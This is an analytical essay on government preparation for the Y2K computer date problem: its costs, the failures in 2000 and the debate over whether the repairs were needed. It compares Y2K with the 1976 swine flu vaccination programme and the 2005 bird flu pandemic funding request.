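Banks, insurers, payroll offices and benefit agencies were badly exposed because so much of their work consists of calculations with dates. Fears about power stations and telephone networks centred on embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as pumps, lifts and traffic lights. *The Year 2000* (1998), a draft report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gave estimates of up to 25 billion installed chips and a failure rate of 1% to 3%. At the upper figure of 25 billion, that would have meant 250 to 750 million faulty chips, many in places nobody had listed.

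Earlier estimates of the share of faulty chips were far too high. According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), tests in the last quarter of 1999 pointed to a rate of 0.001%, or about 250,000 chips out of 25 billion. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that only 83 used dates, and about three of those had a fault.

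Many chips keep time only to measure how long something takes, such as the flow through a pump. Such a chip goes wrong only if it is running when the year changes, and restarting it often fixes the problem. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated repairs between countries, reported that the "failure" of an embedded chip often deprived managers of correct information without interrupting the service. Many financial and business systems, by contrast, would have stopped completely if nobody had repaired them.

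### How a programming fault became a government priority

Programs that dealt with future dates began to fail years before 2000. In the late 1980s the British retailer Marks and Spencer reportedly turned away tinned meat because its stock system read an expiry date in 2000 as 1900. Two-digit years also caused an error in 1992, when Mary Bandar of Winona, Minnesota, who was 104, was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because she was born in "88" and 92 − 88 = 4. Later, about 10% of Visa's card machines could not handle cards that expired after 1999. Visa told its member banks to stop issuing such cards for a while, then prepared to fine banks that had not fixed their machines.

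None of these failures did much damage, but they were early signs of the problem that anyone could understand, and they helped the computer specialists who were warning about it in speeches and articles. These warnings reached technical staff long before they reached the people who controlled budgets. In a British survey of 535 organisations in May 1995, 70% of computer managers were fully aware of the problem, compared with 15% of senior managers. Only 8% of the organisations had carried out a full audit. The New York Stock Exchange was unusual in starting early, and by the end of 1996 it had finished its repairs, which took seven years and cost $30 million.

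In Washington, a few members of Congress took up the issue before the White House did. Representative Stephen Horn's subcommittee held the first congressional hearing on it in April 1996 and began grading federal agencies on report cards. That year Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan commissioned a study from the Congressional Research Service and urged President Clinton to put an aide in charge. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, added Y2K to its list of high-risk problems in February 1997 and went on to issue more than 160 reports and testimony statements, according to its *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000). From May 1997 the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, required large agencies to report every quarter. The first reports showed that 21% of their most important systems were ready.

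Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion in February 1998, nearly two years after Horn's first hearing. Its chairman was John Koskinen, a former deputy director of the budget office. He described his methods in Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* (2020). Koskinen asked every agency for a representative who could make decisions on the spot. The Council also identified about 25 areas outside the federal government, from electricity to water treatment, whose failure would hurt the country. It asked the trade associations in each area to organise the work with a federal agency.

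Companies were reluctant to help each other because their lawyers had told them that sharing information with competitors might break antitrust law, and that they could be sued if the information proved wrong. Congress responded with the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of October 1998, which limited companies' liability for what they disclosed in good faith. Large telephone companies then offered to share what they knew with smaller ones, and electricity companies held regional conferences on chips and testing. Congress also provided $3.35 billion in emergency money for federal repairs in October 1998, and in July 1999 it passed a second law, the Y2K Act, to discourage frivolous lawsuits.

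Readiness rose quickly after that. The White House reported that 79% of important federal systems were ready in February 1999 and 93% in its next quarterly report. By December the figure was 99.9%. The agencies supplied these figures themselves, though auditors checked many of their programmes.

Britain had a public-private body called Taskforce 2000 from 1996, and the Labour government elected in 1997 added a better-funded one, Action 2000. In 1998 ministers from OECD member countries asked the organisation to promote awareness of the year 2000 problem. The OECD found that nearly all its members had set up a coordinating body, but that even the governments with the best reputations had generally done less than half the work on their own systems.

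Poorer countries started later. The World Bank began an outreach programme in 1997, and in December 1998 more than 120 countries sent delegates to a meeting at the United Nations. Koskinen later told Congress that probably half of them "weren't sure why they were there". In February 1999 the UN and the World Bank helped found the Cooperation Center, which sent a bulletin to national coordinators about every ten days. More than 170 countries took part in the second meeting, in June 1999, and by then nearly all had a serious national programme.

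### What the repairs cost

Organisations did not agree on how to count the cost. Some multiplied their lines of code by a standard price per line, and many could not separate the cost of repairs from that of replacements they would have bought anyway.

| What the estimate covers | Amount | Who made it | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | $8.34 billion | Office of Management and Budget | Senate Special Committee |
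| United States, public and private | about $100 billion | Commerce Department | Brown and Campbell |
| United States, public and private | $134 billion | International Data Corporation | Senate Special Committee |
| United States, public and private | $150–225 billion | Gartner Group | Senate Special Committee |
| World, private sector only | $200 billion | not stated | International Y2K Cooperation Center |
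| World | $320 billion | International Data Corporation | Senate Special Committee |
| World | $500 billion | a *Newsweek* journalist | Senate Special Committee |
| World, forecast in 1997 | $1.6 trillion | Software Productivity Research | OECD |

The largest estimate is the least useful, since it includes $300 billion for lawsuits and damages and was made before repair costs fell. In 1996 the usual estimate was $1 to $2 per line of code, and analysts expected a shortage of programmers to push it above $4 by 1998, but automated tools cut it to a few cents. The Commerce Department's estimate of $100 billion is based on several cautious methods and equals about $365 per American. At the peak, in 1998 and 1999, the country was spending about $30 billion a year, which is more per hour than NASA spent on its asteroid search in all of 1998.

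### A deadline in place of an event

Birkland's definition of a focusing event requires suddenness, which Y2K lacked because its date was known in advance. The possible harm was also spread across the whole world, and programmers knew about it years before ministers or the public did. The early failures were too small and scattered to count as the focusing event, and no single failure seems to have prompted the hearings or the laws. The policy was already in place before anything happened on 1 January 2000.

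The year 2000 problem fits better as an anticipatory focusing event, for which a calendar date is a sufficient signal. No disaster had occurred, and policy plainly changed. The fourth condition, that the change would not have come without the signal, is awkward to apply because the deadline was part of the danger. Without the year 2000, there would have been nothing to repair. It makes more sense to ask whether the same governments worked as hard on a similar danger that had no date.

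Computer security is the closest comparison to Y2K, since it involved the same agencies and many of the same machines in the same years. In September 2000, nine months after the agencies had reported 99.9% readiness for Y2K, GAO noted that recent audits had found significant security weaknesses at 24 of the largest agencies. The budget office argued that Y2K had been much simpler because it was finite and had a fixed deadline, while security threats kept changing. That objection is fair, since no repair ends the security problem. Even so, Thomas thinks the lack of a deadline is why the risks from insecure software will keep growing.

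The fixed deadline evidently had some of the effect that a disaster usually has in prompting governments to act. Nobody could dispute or postpone it. Officials who doubt an earthquake forecast can wait for better evidence, but with Y2K that meant waiting for the failures. Planners could also work backwards from the date. In early 1998 the budget office moved up its target for having repaired systems in use, from November 1999 to March 1999, to leave more time for problems.

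Managers could also see the danger by setting a clock forward. In mid-1997 Chrysler shut down an assembly plant in Sterling Heights, Michigan, and turned its clocks to 31 December 1999. The security system would not let anyone in or out, and the time clocks could not have recorded hours for the payroll. A Swedish nuclear utility tried the same thing in mid-1998, expecting no problems, and its computers shut down the reactor. Astronomers could not run such a test on demand and had to point politicians to events on another planet.

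Someone also had to answer for each system. In March 1999 the budget office named a lead agency for each of the 42 programmes that mattered most to the public, such as food stamps and Medicare. According to GAO, each agency had to declare by that autumn that its programme would work from end to end. Koskinen used embarrassment to similar effect, inviting every state to send its Y2K coordinator to a meeting with the National Governors Association, reasoning that a state without one would quickly appoint one. In Nextgov's *Lessons learned* (2000), Anne Reed, the Agriculture Department's chief information officer, said managers had understood that they would be accountable if programmes stopped.

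Young found that some firms did not start preparing until their directors and executives learned that they could be personally liable for failing to take proper precautions. By 1997 most audit firms had told their British clients that they might not approve their accounts without proof that critical systems would work. The US Securities and Exchange Commission reminded public companies that its anti-fraud rules covered what they disclosed about Y2K, and took action against brokers who failed to report on their readiness. Because the date was fixed, everyone knew in advance which day the claims would start, whereas an ordinary disaster can make people liable only after it happens.

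The fixed deadline prompted action only as it came closer and as auditors, regulators and members of Congress attached consequences to missing it. While 2000 was far off, people had a reason to wait. Young guessed that more than half of companies started at least a year later than they should have, many of them because repairs brought in no revenue. In January 1998, with less than two years left, the Federal Aviation Administration still had no central Y2K programme and no complete list of its critical systems.

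Private companies also had their own reasons to act, since a bank that could not calculate interest would soon lose customers. Brown and Campbell thought this incentive was strong enough to prevent damage to the wider economy, though they said public scrutiny had led firms to spend more. Companies would therefore probably have spent much of the $100 billion without Koskinen's Council. The case for the government's influence is stronger for federal agencies, information sharing between competitors, and countries that started late.

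### What failed in 2000

The first trouble came in the last week of 1999, when card machines supplied by HSBC began rejecting valid cards across Britain because they checked dates four working days ahead. According to Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000), staff at the Council's information centre kept watch around the clock from 30 December to 3 January.

The most serious American failure that night was at a military intelligence ground station that processed data from spy satellites. It stopped working shortly after midnight Greenwich time and did not recover fully until 3 January. Thomas attributes this to a faulty repair. At eight American airports, systems that warn of dangerous changes in wind near the runway displayed an error and stopped. They were working again within about two hours, and the weather was calm enough that the outage did not matter. By mid-February, contractors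 for Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099, mostly from clinics and other providers that had not upgraded their software.

Elsewhere the faults were mostly a nuisance. Some shops charged customers' credit cards repeatedly because they had not installed a free upgrade. Three dialysis machines stopped in Egyptian hospitals, but staff quickly fixed them. A video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250 for a film wrongly recorded as a hundred years overdue. On 29 February a Louisiana system that checks whether patients qualify for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, rejected the date and was out of service for about ten hours.

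One failure did real harm at nine British hospitals, which used a program called PathLAN to help estimate the risk that a pregnant woman's baby would have Down's syndrome. That risk rises with the mother's age, and from January 2000 the program got the women's dates of birth wrong. More than 150 women received incorrect results, and some whose pregnancies were at high risk were told they needed no further tests. Nobody noticed the error until a health visitor in Yorkshire saw an unusual number of babies with the condition. The program had worked perfectly for ten years. Its fault was much the same as the one that makes a computer calculate the age of someone born in 1965 as minus 65.

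More failures certainly occurred than anyone recorded, which complicates the later argument over whether the repairs had been necessary. The Senate Special Committee pointed out that companies and countries had no incentive to report problems they could quietly fix. On the Cooperation Center's website, 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, reported no incidents, although reliable news services had described many in those countries.

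## Judging preparation when nothing goes wrong

Very little broke on 1 January 2000. People should have expected this whether the Y2K repairs had worked or most of them had been unnecessary. John Koskinen, who ran the US government's Y2K council, told an interviewer that month that the smooth change of date showed the work had succeeded, according to the US government news service USINFO (2000). Sceptics thought it showed that the danger had never been serious.

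Any government that prepares early faces this difficulty, and DeLeo gives it as one reason so few do. One way around it is to look at those who did not prepare, which for Y2K included whole countries and about 1.5 million small American firms.

### The case for "fix on failure"

John Quiggin, an economist at the University of Queensland, argued in the Australian press before the date that the bug might never cause problems. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin 2005) makes the fullest case that most of the money spent on preparing was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and its head estimated later that year that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Italian organisations repaired only their critical systems, and most advocates of a serious effort thought even that work inadequate. Much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing. In November 1999 Taskforce 2000,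 the British awareness body, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around New Year. The American and Australian governments planned to withdraw all but essential embassy staff from some of the countries that had fallen behind, but neither Italy nor any of the others had serious trouble.

Small firms did about as well. A few days before the date, Koskinen told The Christian Science Monitor (*The challenge of Y2K*) that some of the small businesses that had decided to wait for problems might close. *Most small businesses win their Y2K gamble* (Hoover, 2000) reported that the Commerce Department's help centre for small businesses took about 40 calls on 3 January, the first working day, much the same as on the days before. The centre's manager had heard of corrupted spreadsheets, but of no firm that could not ship its goods or pay its staff.

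These firms had followed a policy that Quiggin calls "fix on failure", which means leaving software alone until it goes wrong and then repairing it. Most organisations treat most bugs this way. Quiggin wanted vigorous repairs before they failed only for systems that have to run continuously, such as aircraft navigation. For everything else, he saw good reasons to wait. Computers go wrong all the time, so offices already have ways of coping. Where a failure would be intolerable, engineers usually build in a backup. An embedded chip loses its date whenever someone changes the battery, so a machine that could not work without the right date would have broken down long before 2000.

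Quiggin also used the industry's own forecast against it. The Gartner Group, a consultancy that did much to spread concern about Y2K, had estimated that 35% of failures would come during 1999, as programs began to handle later dates, which implied about twice as many in 2000. No critical system had failed in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero. But people were repairing systems throughout 1999, so the lack of failures in either year could mean that the repairs worked or that the threat was small. Quiggin's partial answer is that some poorly prepared organisations had also moved into their 2000 financial year without trouble.

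Quiggin argues that sensible people spent so much because blame was lopsided. A manager who recommended waiting would get little credit for the money saved and all the blame for a breakdown, while one who repaired everything could attribute a quiet New Year to the repairs. Lawsuits made the imbalance worse, especially in the United States, and Quiggin thinks this helps explain why the alarm was largely confined to English-speaking countries. Umpleby, who studied Y2K as a management problem, describes the manager of a large British project who privately expected the effects to be small but did not tell the worried directors, because the project needed their support.

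Hardly anyone checked afterwards whether the Y2K preparations had been worthwhile. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, but its government's 17-page report on the programme did not compare costs with benefits. Quiggin's 2004 draft of the article cites a survey of 1,750 computer professionals and consumers, 63% of whom thought Y2K had been mostly hype.

### The reply from people who did the repairs

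The best-known defenders of the Y2K repairs had a stake in them, but they also knew what engineers had found. Martyn Thomas had run Deloitte's Y2K services, and Robin Guenier had led Taskforce 2000, which had warned people against travelling to Italy.

Thomas lists serious faults found in testing. Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missile would not have fired. The US Coast Guard found errors that would have made ships lose control of their steering, and others that would have disabled their fire detection. BP told Thomas's consultants that a single error on its oil platforms had justified its whole Y2K programme. When engineers at the Millennium Dome in London set the clocks to five minutes before midnight and waited, the error messages scrolled off the screen too fast to read.

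Thomas explains Italy's case by saying that the latecomers "were rescued" by everyone else. Once a manufacturer had corrected a program, its customers could install the correction, even if they had never thought about the year 2000. Nir Oren, a computer scientist, makes the same point in The Conversation. The Senate Special Committee added local reasons. Multinational companies had repaired their plants abroad and pushed their host countries to do the same. Many operators ran equipment by hand over New Year or had extra staff standing by, and many set their clocks back, which postponed the problem.

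Quiggin doubts the theory that countries which did little, such as Italy, were rescued by other countries' work. The alarm had rested on the idea that faults were hidden in millions of separate devices, each of which someone had to inspect, so work done abroad could not have protected Italy's lifts. And if Italy could rely on other countries' work, Australia could have done the same. The first objection is a good one against the fears about embedded chips, but it has less force against packaged software, where one repair serves every copy. The second is weaker because someone had to make the repairs first, though suppliers might have done so without being asked, since their customers would otherwise have sued them.

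Italy also did more than its reputation suggests. The International Y2K Cooperation Center compared countries' 1999 spending per telephone line, using the number of lines as a rough measure of computerisation. The United States spent about $195, Italy $97 and Venezuela $38. The comparison makes late starters look better because it leaves out 1998, when Americans were already spending heavily. Even so, Italy spent half the American rate in the final year, which makes it a poor example of a country that did nothing. Bulgaria, which spent $2 per line to Sweden's $318, would be a much better example for Quiggin's argument.

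Guenier (2000), in *Y2K aftermath*, compares the repairs to fire insurance. People who did little were lucky, like an uninsured homeowner whose house does not burn down, and their luck does not mean everyone else wasted their premiums. Guenier points out that insurers would not cover Y2K losses except on near-impossible terms. He takes this as a sign that professionals saw the risk as real, though insurers also refuse risks they don't know how to price.

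The comparison with fire insurance leaves out the size of the premium, which can be too high. Guenier partly concedes this. Large computer projects normally finish late and full of mistakes, so if repairs alone had prevented disaster, some companies should have botched theirs and suffered one, but almost none did. "Perhaps companies did spend too much," he writes. Thomas also accepts that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat to sell things, although he thinks some exaggeration was necessary to get anyone's attention.

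### How much a quiet country should count

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose someone begins undecided, with a 50% belief that the repair work was needed, and then learns that a certain country had a quiet New Year. The new belief is

P(needed | quiet) = 0.5 × P(quiet | needed) ÷ [0.5 × P(quiet | needed) + 0.5 × P(quiet | not needed)]

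Suppose also that a country has a 0.95 chance of avoiding trouble if the work was not needed. The conclusion then depends only on its chance of avoiding trouble if the work *was* needed.

| Country that stayed quiet | Chance of quiet if the work was needed | Chance of quiet if it was not | Belief that the work was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared | 0.9 | 0.95 | 49% |
| Unprepared, with no outside help | 0.2 | 0.95 | 17% |
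| Unprepared, but protected by repairs made abroad | 0.7 | 0.95 | 42% |

For the unprepared country with no help, the probability is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.475), or about 17%. With help from abroad, it is 0.35 ÷ (0.35 + 0.475), or about 42%. A quiet New Year in the United States, which had prepared, should hardly have changed anyone's mind. A quiet New Year in Italy should have changed it a lot if Italy was on its own, but only a little if patches from abroad had already fixed its software. Much of the disagreement between Quiggin and Thomas is about whether an unprepared country's chance of a quiet New Year, if the danger was real, was closer to 0.2 or to 0.7.

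Dozens of unprepared countries stayed quiet, but they ran much of the same software and received the same corrections, so whatever protected one of them probably protected the others. They therefore can't be counted as separate tests. If they could, a second quiet country would lower the 17% to 4%, and a few more would bring it close to zero.

### Evidence that separates the two views

The most useful evidence comes from software that nobody had repaired, running either in 2000 or with its clock set forward. Its behaviour helps show whether the danger was real or exaggerated, because no patch could have prevented a failure. Clock tests of this kind at Chrysler's assembly plant and the Swedish nuclear reactor both found serious faults. But people retold these tests because they went badly, so they don't show how common such faults were. Measuring that would require a survey of everything an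 organisation owned.

Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, helped to oversee a survey of the university's systems for Y2K faults. The university had more than a hundred departments and about thirty colleges, which between them treated patients, operated particle accelerators and ran what amounted to hotels. In July 1998 Anderson had told them that there was perhaps a 5% chance of serious disruption across Britain, and a 20% chance that Y2K would do no measurable damage to the economy. The survey made him much less worried. *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson 1999) reports that most systems were fine, and that most of the others only needed the date reset by hand. None of the faults would have seriously affected the university's business, even if ignored until January. If an electronic door lock failed, for example, someone could fit a metal one in half an hour.

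Anderson makes a good witness. He published on 11 December 1999, before anyone knew how things would turn out, and he had no record as a sceptic to defend. In 1996 the possibility of chaos had been one of his reasons for buying a secluded house with a well and a wood-fired stove. (By the time he wrote, the well had broken, and he wasn't sure he could be bothered to fix it.)

Anderson's survey also supports part of Thomas's reply. Some of the university's most expensive equipment, including its magnetic resonance scanners, would have failed without new software, which the manufacturers supplied in time. Cambridge therefore had little trouble partly because a handful of manufacturers had made repairs. But hundreds of British hospitals, medical schools and laboratories each wrote to these same suppliers and got back the same evasive letters, which seemed to have been drafted by lawyers. Anderson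 concluded that most of the effort had been wasted. On this evidence, the repairs were often worth making, and much of the waste came from thousands of customers separately checking equipment they could not repair.

Quiggin's argument from earlier dates is weaker. He reasoned that every leap year since the 1960s must have caused date errors, and that these must all have been trivial because nobody had publicised them. Thomas cites a counterexample from an aluminium plant. On 31 December 1996, the 366th day of a leap year, a control system there subtracted 366 from 366. It had no instructions for a result of zero, so it shut the plant down, which damaged equipment and delayed production for a long time. Staff at a sister plant in Tasmania, which ran the same software, heard about the failure just in time to override their system by hand.

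The faults that people reported in January 2000 are harder to use as evidence. Many turned out to be everyday breakdowns, according to Scientific American's *The Glitch That Didn't Steal New Year's*. Computerworld's *Y2K* reports that telephone connections to American emergency centres ordinarily failed somewhere in the country nearly every week. Thomas's list of failures includes an emergency line in Florida and power cuts in Hawaii, which may have had nothing to do with the date. But many real Y2K faults went unreported.

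PathLAN, the program that gave pregnant women in Britain the wrong results, is the example that counts most against fix on failure. The policy only works if somebody notices the failure. A shopkeeper can see that a till has stopped, but a wrong estimate of a baby's risk looks like a right one. Quiggin's exception for systems that must run continuously would not have covered a laboratory program like this. To cover it, the exception would also have to include any system whose mistakes are harmful and hard to see.

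The evidence is strong that most small firms lost little by waiting, and that the search for faulty chips was far larger than it needed to be. The evidence is fairly strong that big systems full of dates, such as those of banks and benefit offices, needed repair. In *Y2K*, a retrospective 25 years on, Quiggin now agrees that the work was a success for large organisations whose critical systems needed correct dates, and complains mainly about the time and money everybody else spent.

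A lot of spending falls between those two groups, and no one has properly assessed it. International Data Corporation, a research firm, estimated that the United States had wasted $31 billion to $41 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Year 2000 Bug Triggers Few Disruptions* (2000). That would be roughly a quarter to a third of the firm's estimate of total American spending, but it produced the figure on the first working day of the year, when it can't have had much evidence. *Background*, a chapter of a National Research Council study of how the US Air Force handled Y2K, found "surprisingly little analysis" of the subject after the date had passed. It does cite Mark Anderson and colleagues (2006), who found in the journal *Management Science* that companies which had invested heavily in computers before 2000 were better placed to do business online afterwards. Some of the money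 may therefore have bought something useful even where it prevented no failures, though well-run companies might have done better online in any case.

### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

Unneeded Y2K repairs mostly wasted money. A vaccination programme can also injure people, and the United States had learned this two decades earlier.

In January and February 1976, soldiers fell ill with flu at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Harvey Fineberg, a public health specialist, told WNYC Studios that one of them left his sickbed for a forced march, collapsed and died. The Centers for Disease Control (CDC) identified a swine flu virus of the type that scientists then held responsible for the 1918–19 pandemic. Several hundred soldiers had caught it. A virus of this type had not spread among people since the 1920s, so few younger Americans would have had any immunity, and the outbreak might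 have been an early sign of another pandemic.

In March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the entire population, for which Congress provided $135 million. Vaccinations began in October. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) recounts that more than 40 million Americans received the vaccine, but the disease never reappeared. By December doctors had linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that often paralyses people and sometimes kills them, and the government stopped the programme. Later studies put the added risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or around 400 extra cases among 40 million people. The vaccine would have prevented vastly more harm than this if a pandemic like that of 1918 had come, but none did, so these cases were the programme's main visible effect.

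Joseph Califano became secretary of health, education and welfare in January 1977. He recalls in his introduction to Neustadt and Fineberg that within two weeks he had to decide whether to release flu vaccine that officials had withheld after the link became known. He then asked Fineberg and the historian Richard Neustadt, both at Harvard, to find out what had gone wrong. According to Government Executive's *Flu's Fine Line* (2009), they interviewed all the main participants and wrote a 189-page report.

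Neustadt and Fineberg criticised specialists for being overconfident in theories based on very little evidence, and officials for deciding more in March than they had to. They did not blame the officials for failing to foresee that the virus would vanish. Manufacturers need months to make a flu vaccine, so the government could not delay ordering it, but it could have decided later whether to inject people with it. One of the government's advisers, Russell Alexander, had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were signs of a dangerous pandemic. He told Neustadt and Fineberg that "you should be conservative about putting foreign material into the human body". But he was a mild man who did not press the point, and other members of the advisory group only vaguely remembered him mentioning stockpiling.

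A serious argument against Alexander's idea was that flu can cross a country faster than clinics can vaccinate its people, so vaccine in a warehouse might have reached many of them too late. That argument was much stronger in March than in October, after more than half a year without another outbreak, yet nothing required anyone to reconsider the plan. In June 1977 the General Accounting Office made one major recommendation about the programme, that officials who have to act on very limited scientific data should decide in advance when they will formally review the decision. Neustadt and Fineberg discuss this recommendation in their closing chapter, *Reflections*.

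### Bad decisions and unnecessary ones

The fair way to judge a decision is by what people could have known when they made it, because a good decision can still prove unnecessary. If swine flu had swept the country in November 1976, Ford would have looked far-sighted, but his decision in March would have been no sounder. By this test, ordering the vaccine was sensible, but committing the country to inject it was a poor decision, because the government could have stored the vaccine and left open whether to use it.

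The decision to start Y2K repairs looks sound. The Commerce Department estimated their cost at $100 billion, about 1% of American economic output in 1999. Very roughly, the repairs were worth that cost if they removed a one-in-ten chance of losing a tenth of a year's output. In 1997 no one could rule out a risk of that size. Engineers did not know which chips used dates, and Chrysler's test that year had knocked out a factory's security system. When the date changed, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson admitted to reporters that many countries had spent far less and had few problems, but said it would have been irresponsible for the government not to respond as it did, according to Nextgov (1999).

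That defence gets weaker as the date approaches. Quiggin argues that the evidence for a cheaper policy was clearly decisive by mid-1999, and some officials were still urging small businesses to act that autumn. But Americans were spending about $30 billion a year by then, so even a government that had adopted his view in January 1999 could have saved at most about $30 billion of the $100 billion. To save most of the money, it would have had to choose the cheaper policy before 1999, when the evidence was not yet decisive.

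Both episodes affected trust in experts after the spending ended. The summary of Neustadt and Fineberg's report describes "a progressive loss of credibility for public health authorities", which can make people slower to believe the next warning. Thomas complains that people now cite Y2K as a reason to ignore experts on climate change, and Oren has heard opponents of vaccination make the same argument.

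Quiggin observes that nobody sued the organisations that overspent on Y2K or otherwise held them to account. By contrast, Califano dismissed David Sencer, the CDC director who had championed the swine flu programme. Shareholders and taxpayers shared the cost of the unneeded Y2K repairs and barely noticed it, whereas the swine flu vaccine injured particular people, who could go to court. An official comparing the two cases might conclude that overreacting carries little personal risk as long as it wastes only money.

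Quiggin would like governments to appoint someone to argue against the consensus, as the Catholic Church did with the devil's advocate, who collected the evidence against proposed saints. He notes that Pope John Paul II abolished the office in 1983 and then created more saints than all his predecessors since the sixteenth century combined. Quiggin doubts that even a devil's advocate would have prevented the overspending on Y2K, but he thinks one might have reduced it.

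## Bird flu in 2005 and the pandemic plans

On 1 November 2005 George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion in emergency money to prepare for a flu pandemic, as another president had done before the swine flu vaccinations of 1976. The request was mainly a response to H5N1, a bird flu that had killed about 60 people in Southeast Asia but was not yet spreading among people and had infected nobody in the United States. Congress provided most of the money within eight months, but it was also dealing with the aftermath of Hurricane Katrina, so it is hard to tell how much of the response was due to the flu.

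### Why so few cases caused alarm

H5N1 first infected people in Hong Kong in 1997, when 18 fell ill and six died. Lister (2005), in *Pandemic Influenza*, describes this as the first time a bird flu virus was shown to pass directly from birds to people. The authorities immediately killed some 1.5 million poultry. The World Health Organization (WHO) thought the cull had probably prevented a larger human outbreak, according to UN News' *Three cases of potentially deadly 'bird flu' confirmed in Viet Nam* (2004). But the virus survived in the region's birds, and in late 2003 people began dying of it again.

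WHO (2007) described 205 cases of bird flu that laboratories had confirmed by the end of April 2006. Of these patients, 56% died, with half of those deaths coming within nine days of falling ill, and 90% of the patients were under 40. The flu of 1918 had also been most dangerous to healthy young adults, but it killed no more than about 2% of the Americans who caught it. So many caught it, however, that 675,000 died, as the historian John Barry testified at a Senate Appropriations Committee hearing the day after Bush's request (*Funding Needs for Pandemic Influenza Preparedness*, 2006).

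The true death rate of H5N1 was probably lower than 56%, because WHO counted only laboratory-confirmed cases and people with mild illness seldom get tested. In Indonesia, for example, the government had counted 40 cases and 15 deaths (38%) by 1 November 2005, while WHO had confirmed nine cases, five of them fatal, according to CIDRAP News' *Vietnam reports another victim of avian flu*. Even a death rate of 38% was many times that of the 1918 pandemic.

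Human cases of H5N1 bird flu were few but rising. WHO's *Cumulative number of confirmed human cases for avian influenza A(H5N1)* (2026) lists 4 cases in 2003, 46 in 2004, 98 in 2005 and 115 in 2006. CIDRAP News' *H5N1's human toll rises, poultry outbreaks plague several countries* (2005) put the total at 121 cases and 62 deaths a week before Bush's speech, and WHO had confirmed one more case by the day of the speech. The virus was spreading much faster among birds. It infected wild migratory species as well as chickens and ducks, and it reached Europe in the autumn of 2005.

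To cause a pandemic, H5N1 still had to gain the ability to pass easily from person to person. It could do so through its own mutations, or by infecting someone who already had ordinary flu and swapping genes with that virus inside the same cell, a process called reassortment. Julie Gerberding, director of the CDC, told senators that the result could be a virus as severe as H5N1 that also spread easily, and that people had little natural immunity to it. WHO therefore wanted to know whether people who fell ill together in one place had caught the virus from birds or from each other. A WHO notice reprinted in the Government of Canada's *International Notes* (2005) called for urgent investigation of every such cluster.

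Nobody could say how likely this change was, but part of the case for preparing did not depend on H5N1. Michael Leavitt, the secretary of health and human services, told the Senate hearing that there had been ten flu pandemics in 300 years. That is about a 3% chance of a pandemic each year, and it had given the government much the same reason to prepare in 1995.

### Old drafts, a history book and a closed briefing

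Federal flu experts had started drafting a pandemic plan in 1991. Peter Patriarca, who worked on the plan until he retired in 2001, said he and a few colleagues took their drafts to top officials several times, and the officials would ask, "How likely is this?" (Harris, 2005, *Administration's Flu Plan Gets Mixed Reception in Congress*).

In the best-known account of what changed, Bush spent part of the summer of 2005 at his Texas ranch reading *The Great Influenza*, Barry's history of the 1918 pandemic. Fran Townsend, his homeland security adviser, later recalled that he gave her the book when he returned and said, "We need a national strategy." She was already dealing with terrorism, hurricanes and wildfires, and she responded, "What?" Bush replied that a pandemic might not come during his presidency, but the country needed the plan. Good Morning America's *George W. Bush in 2005* tells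 this story and dates the start of the plan to that conversation.

The story is probably true in outline, but the planning began earlier. Bush's adviser on biological defence said in the White House's *Press Briefing on the Avian Flu by Dr. Rajeev Venkayya* (2005) that work on the budget "began back in the spring". The administration had already asked for $150 million in July to buy antiviral drugs and trial vaccines. Some details of the later account are also wrong. In it, Bush reads an advance copy, but the book had been on sale since February 2004. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Salts His Summer With Eclectic Reading List*, written during his holiday, reports that he had an advance copy of a different book, a life of Tsar Alexander II. It also reports that Barry had been advising senior officials on and off since his book came out and had just had lunch with Leavitt.

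Barry was a policy entrepreneur well before President Bush read his book. The book may still have mattered, because it gave Bush a personal interest in a plan that his aides had reasons to delay.

The turning point in Congress was a closed briefing on 28 September, when Leavitt and other health officials told senators that a pandemic could kill between 100,000 and 2 million Americans. Officials had published these figures many times, but people who attended said that hearing them in a closed session made them seem urgent. Harry Reid, the Senate's Democratic leader, said the briefing "scared the hell out of me" (Harris, 2005, *Fear of Flu Outbreak Rattles Washington*). The next day the Senate added $3.9 billion for flu to a defence spending bill.

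Two Republican senators objected during that day's debate, which the Congressional Record (2005) reproduces. Richard Burr of North Carolina said the pandemic might be years away, and by then the virus could have changed so much that the drugs and vaccines on sale in 2005 would be of little use. He wanted a system for developing new ones before Congress spent anything. Mike Enzi of Wyoming complained that flu had no place in a defence bill and said there was already a fund for such emergencies. Neither disputed that a pandemic was a serious danger. A sponsor answered worries about the cost by pointing out that $3.9 billion was less than the war in Iraq cost in a month.

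In late October the Senate voted for almost $8 billion in another bill, a week before Bush made his own request. Tom Harkin, the Iowa Democrat who had led the effort with the Republican Arlen Specter, was pleased that the president's plan closely resembled theirs. He explained the resemblance by saying "we're all talking to the same people" in the health agencies and drug companies. In Kingdon's terms, the solution was ready before the policy window opened.

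### What the $7.1 billion was for

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2005) divides the request into six main items, which add up to slightly less than the total.

| Purpose | Amount requested |
|---|---|
| Faster vaccine production, using cells instead of eggs | $2.8 billion |
| Vaccine purchases | $1.519 billion |
| Stockpiles of antiviral drugs | $1.029 billion |
| Development of new treatments and vaccines | $800 million |
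| Federal, state and local readiness | $644 million |
| Detection and containment of outbreaks abroad | $251 million |

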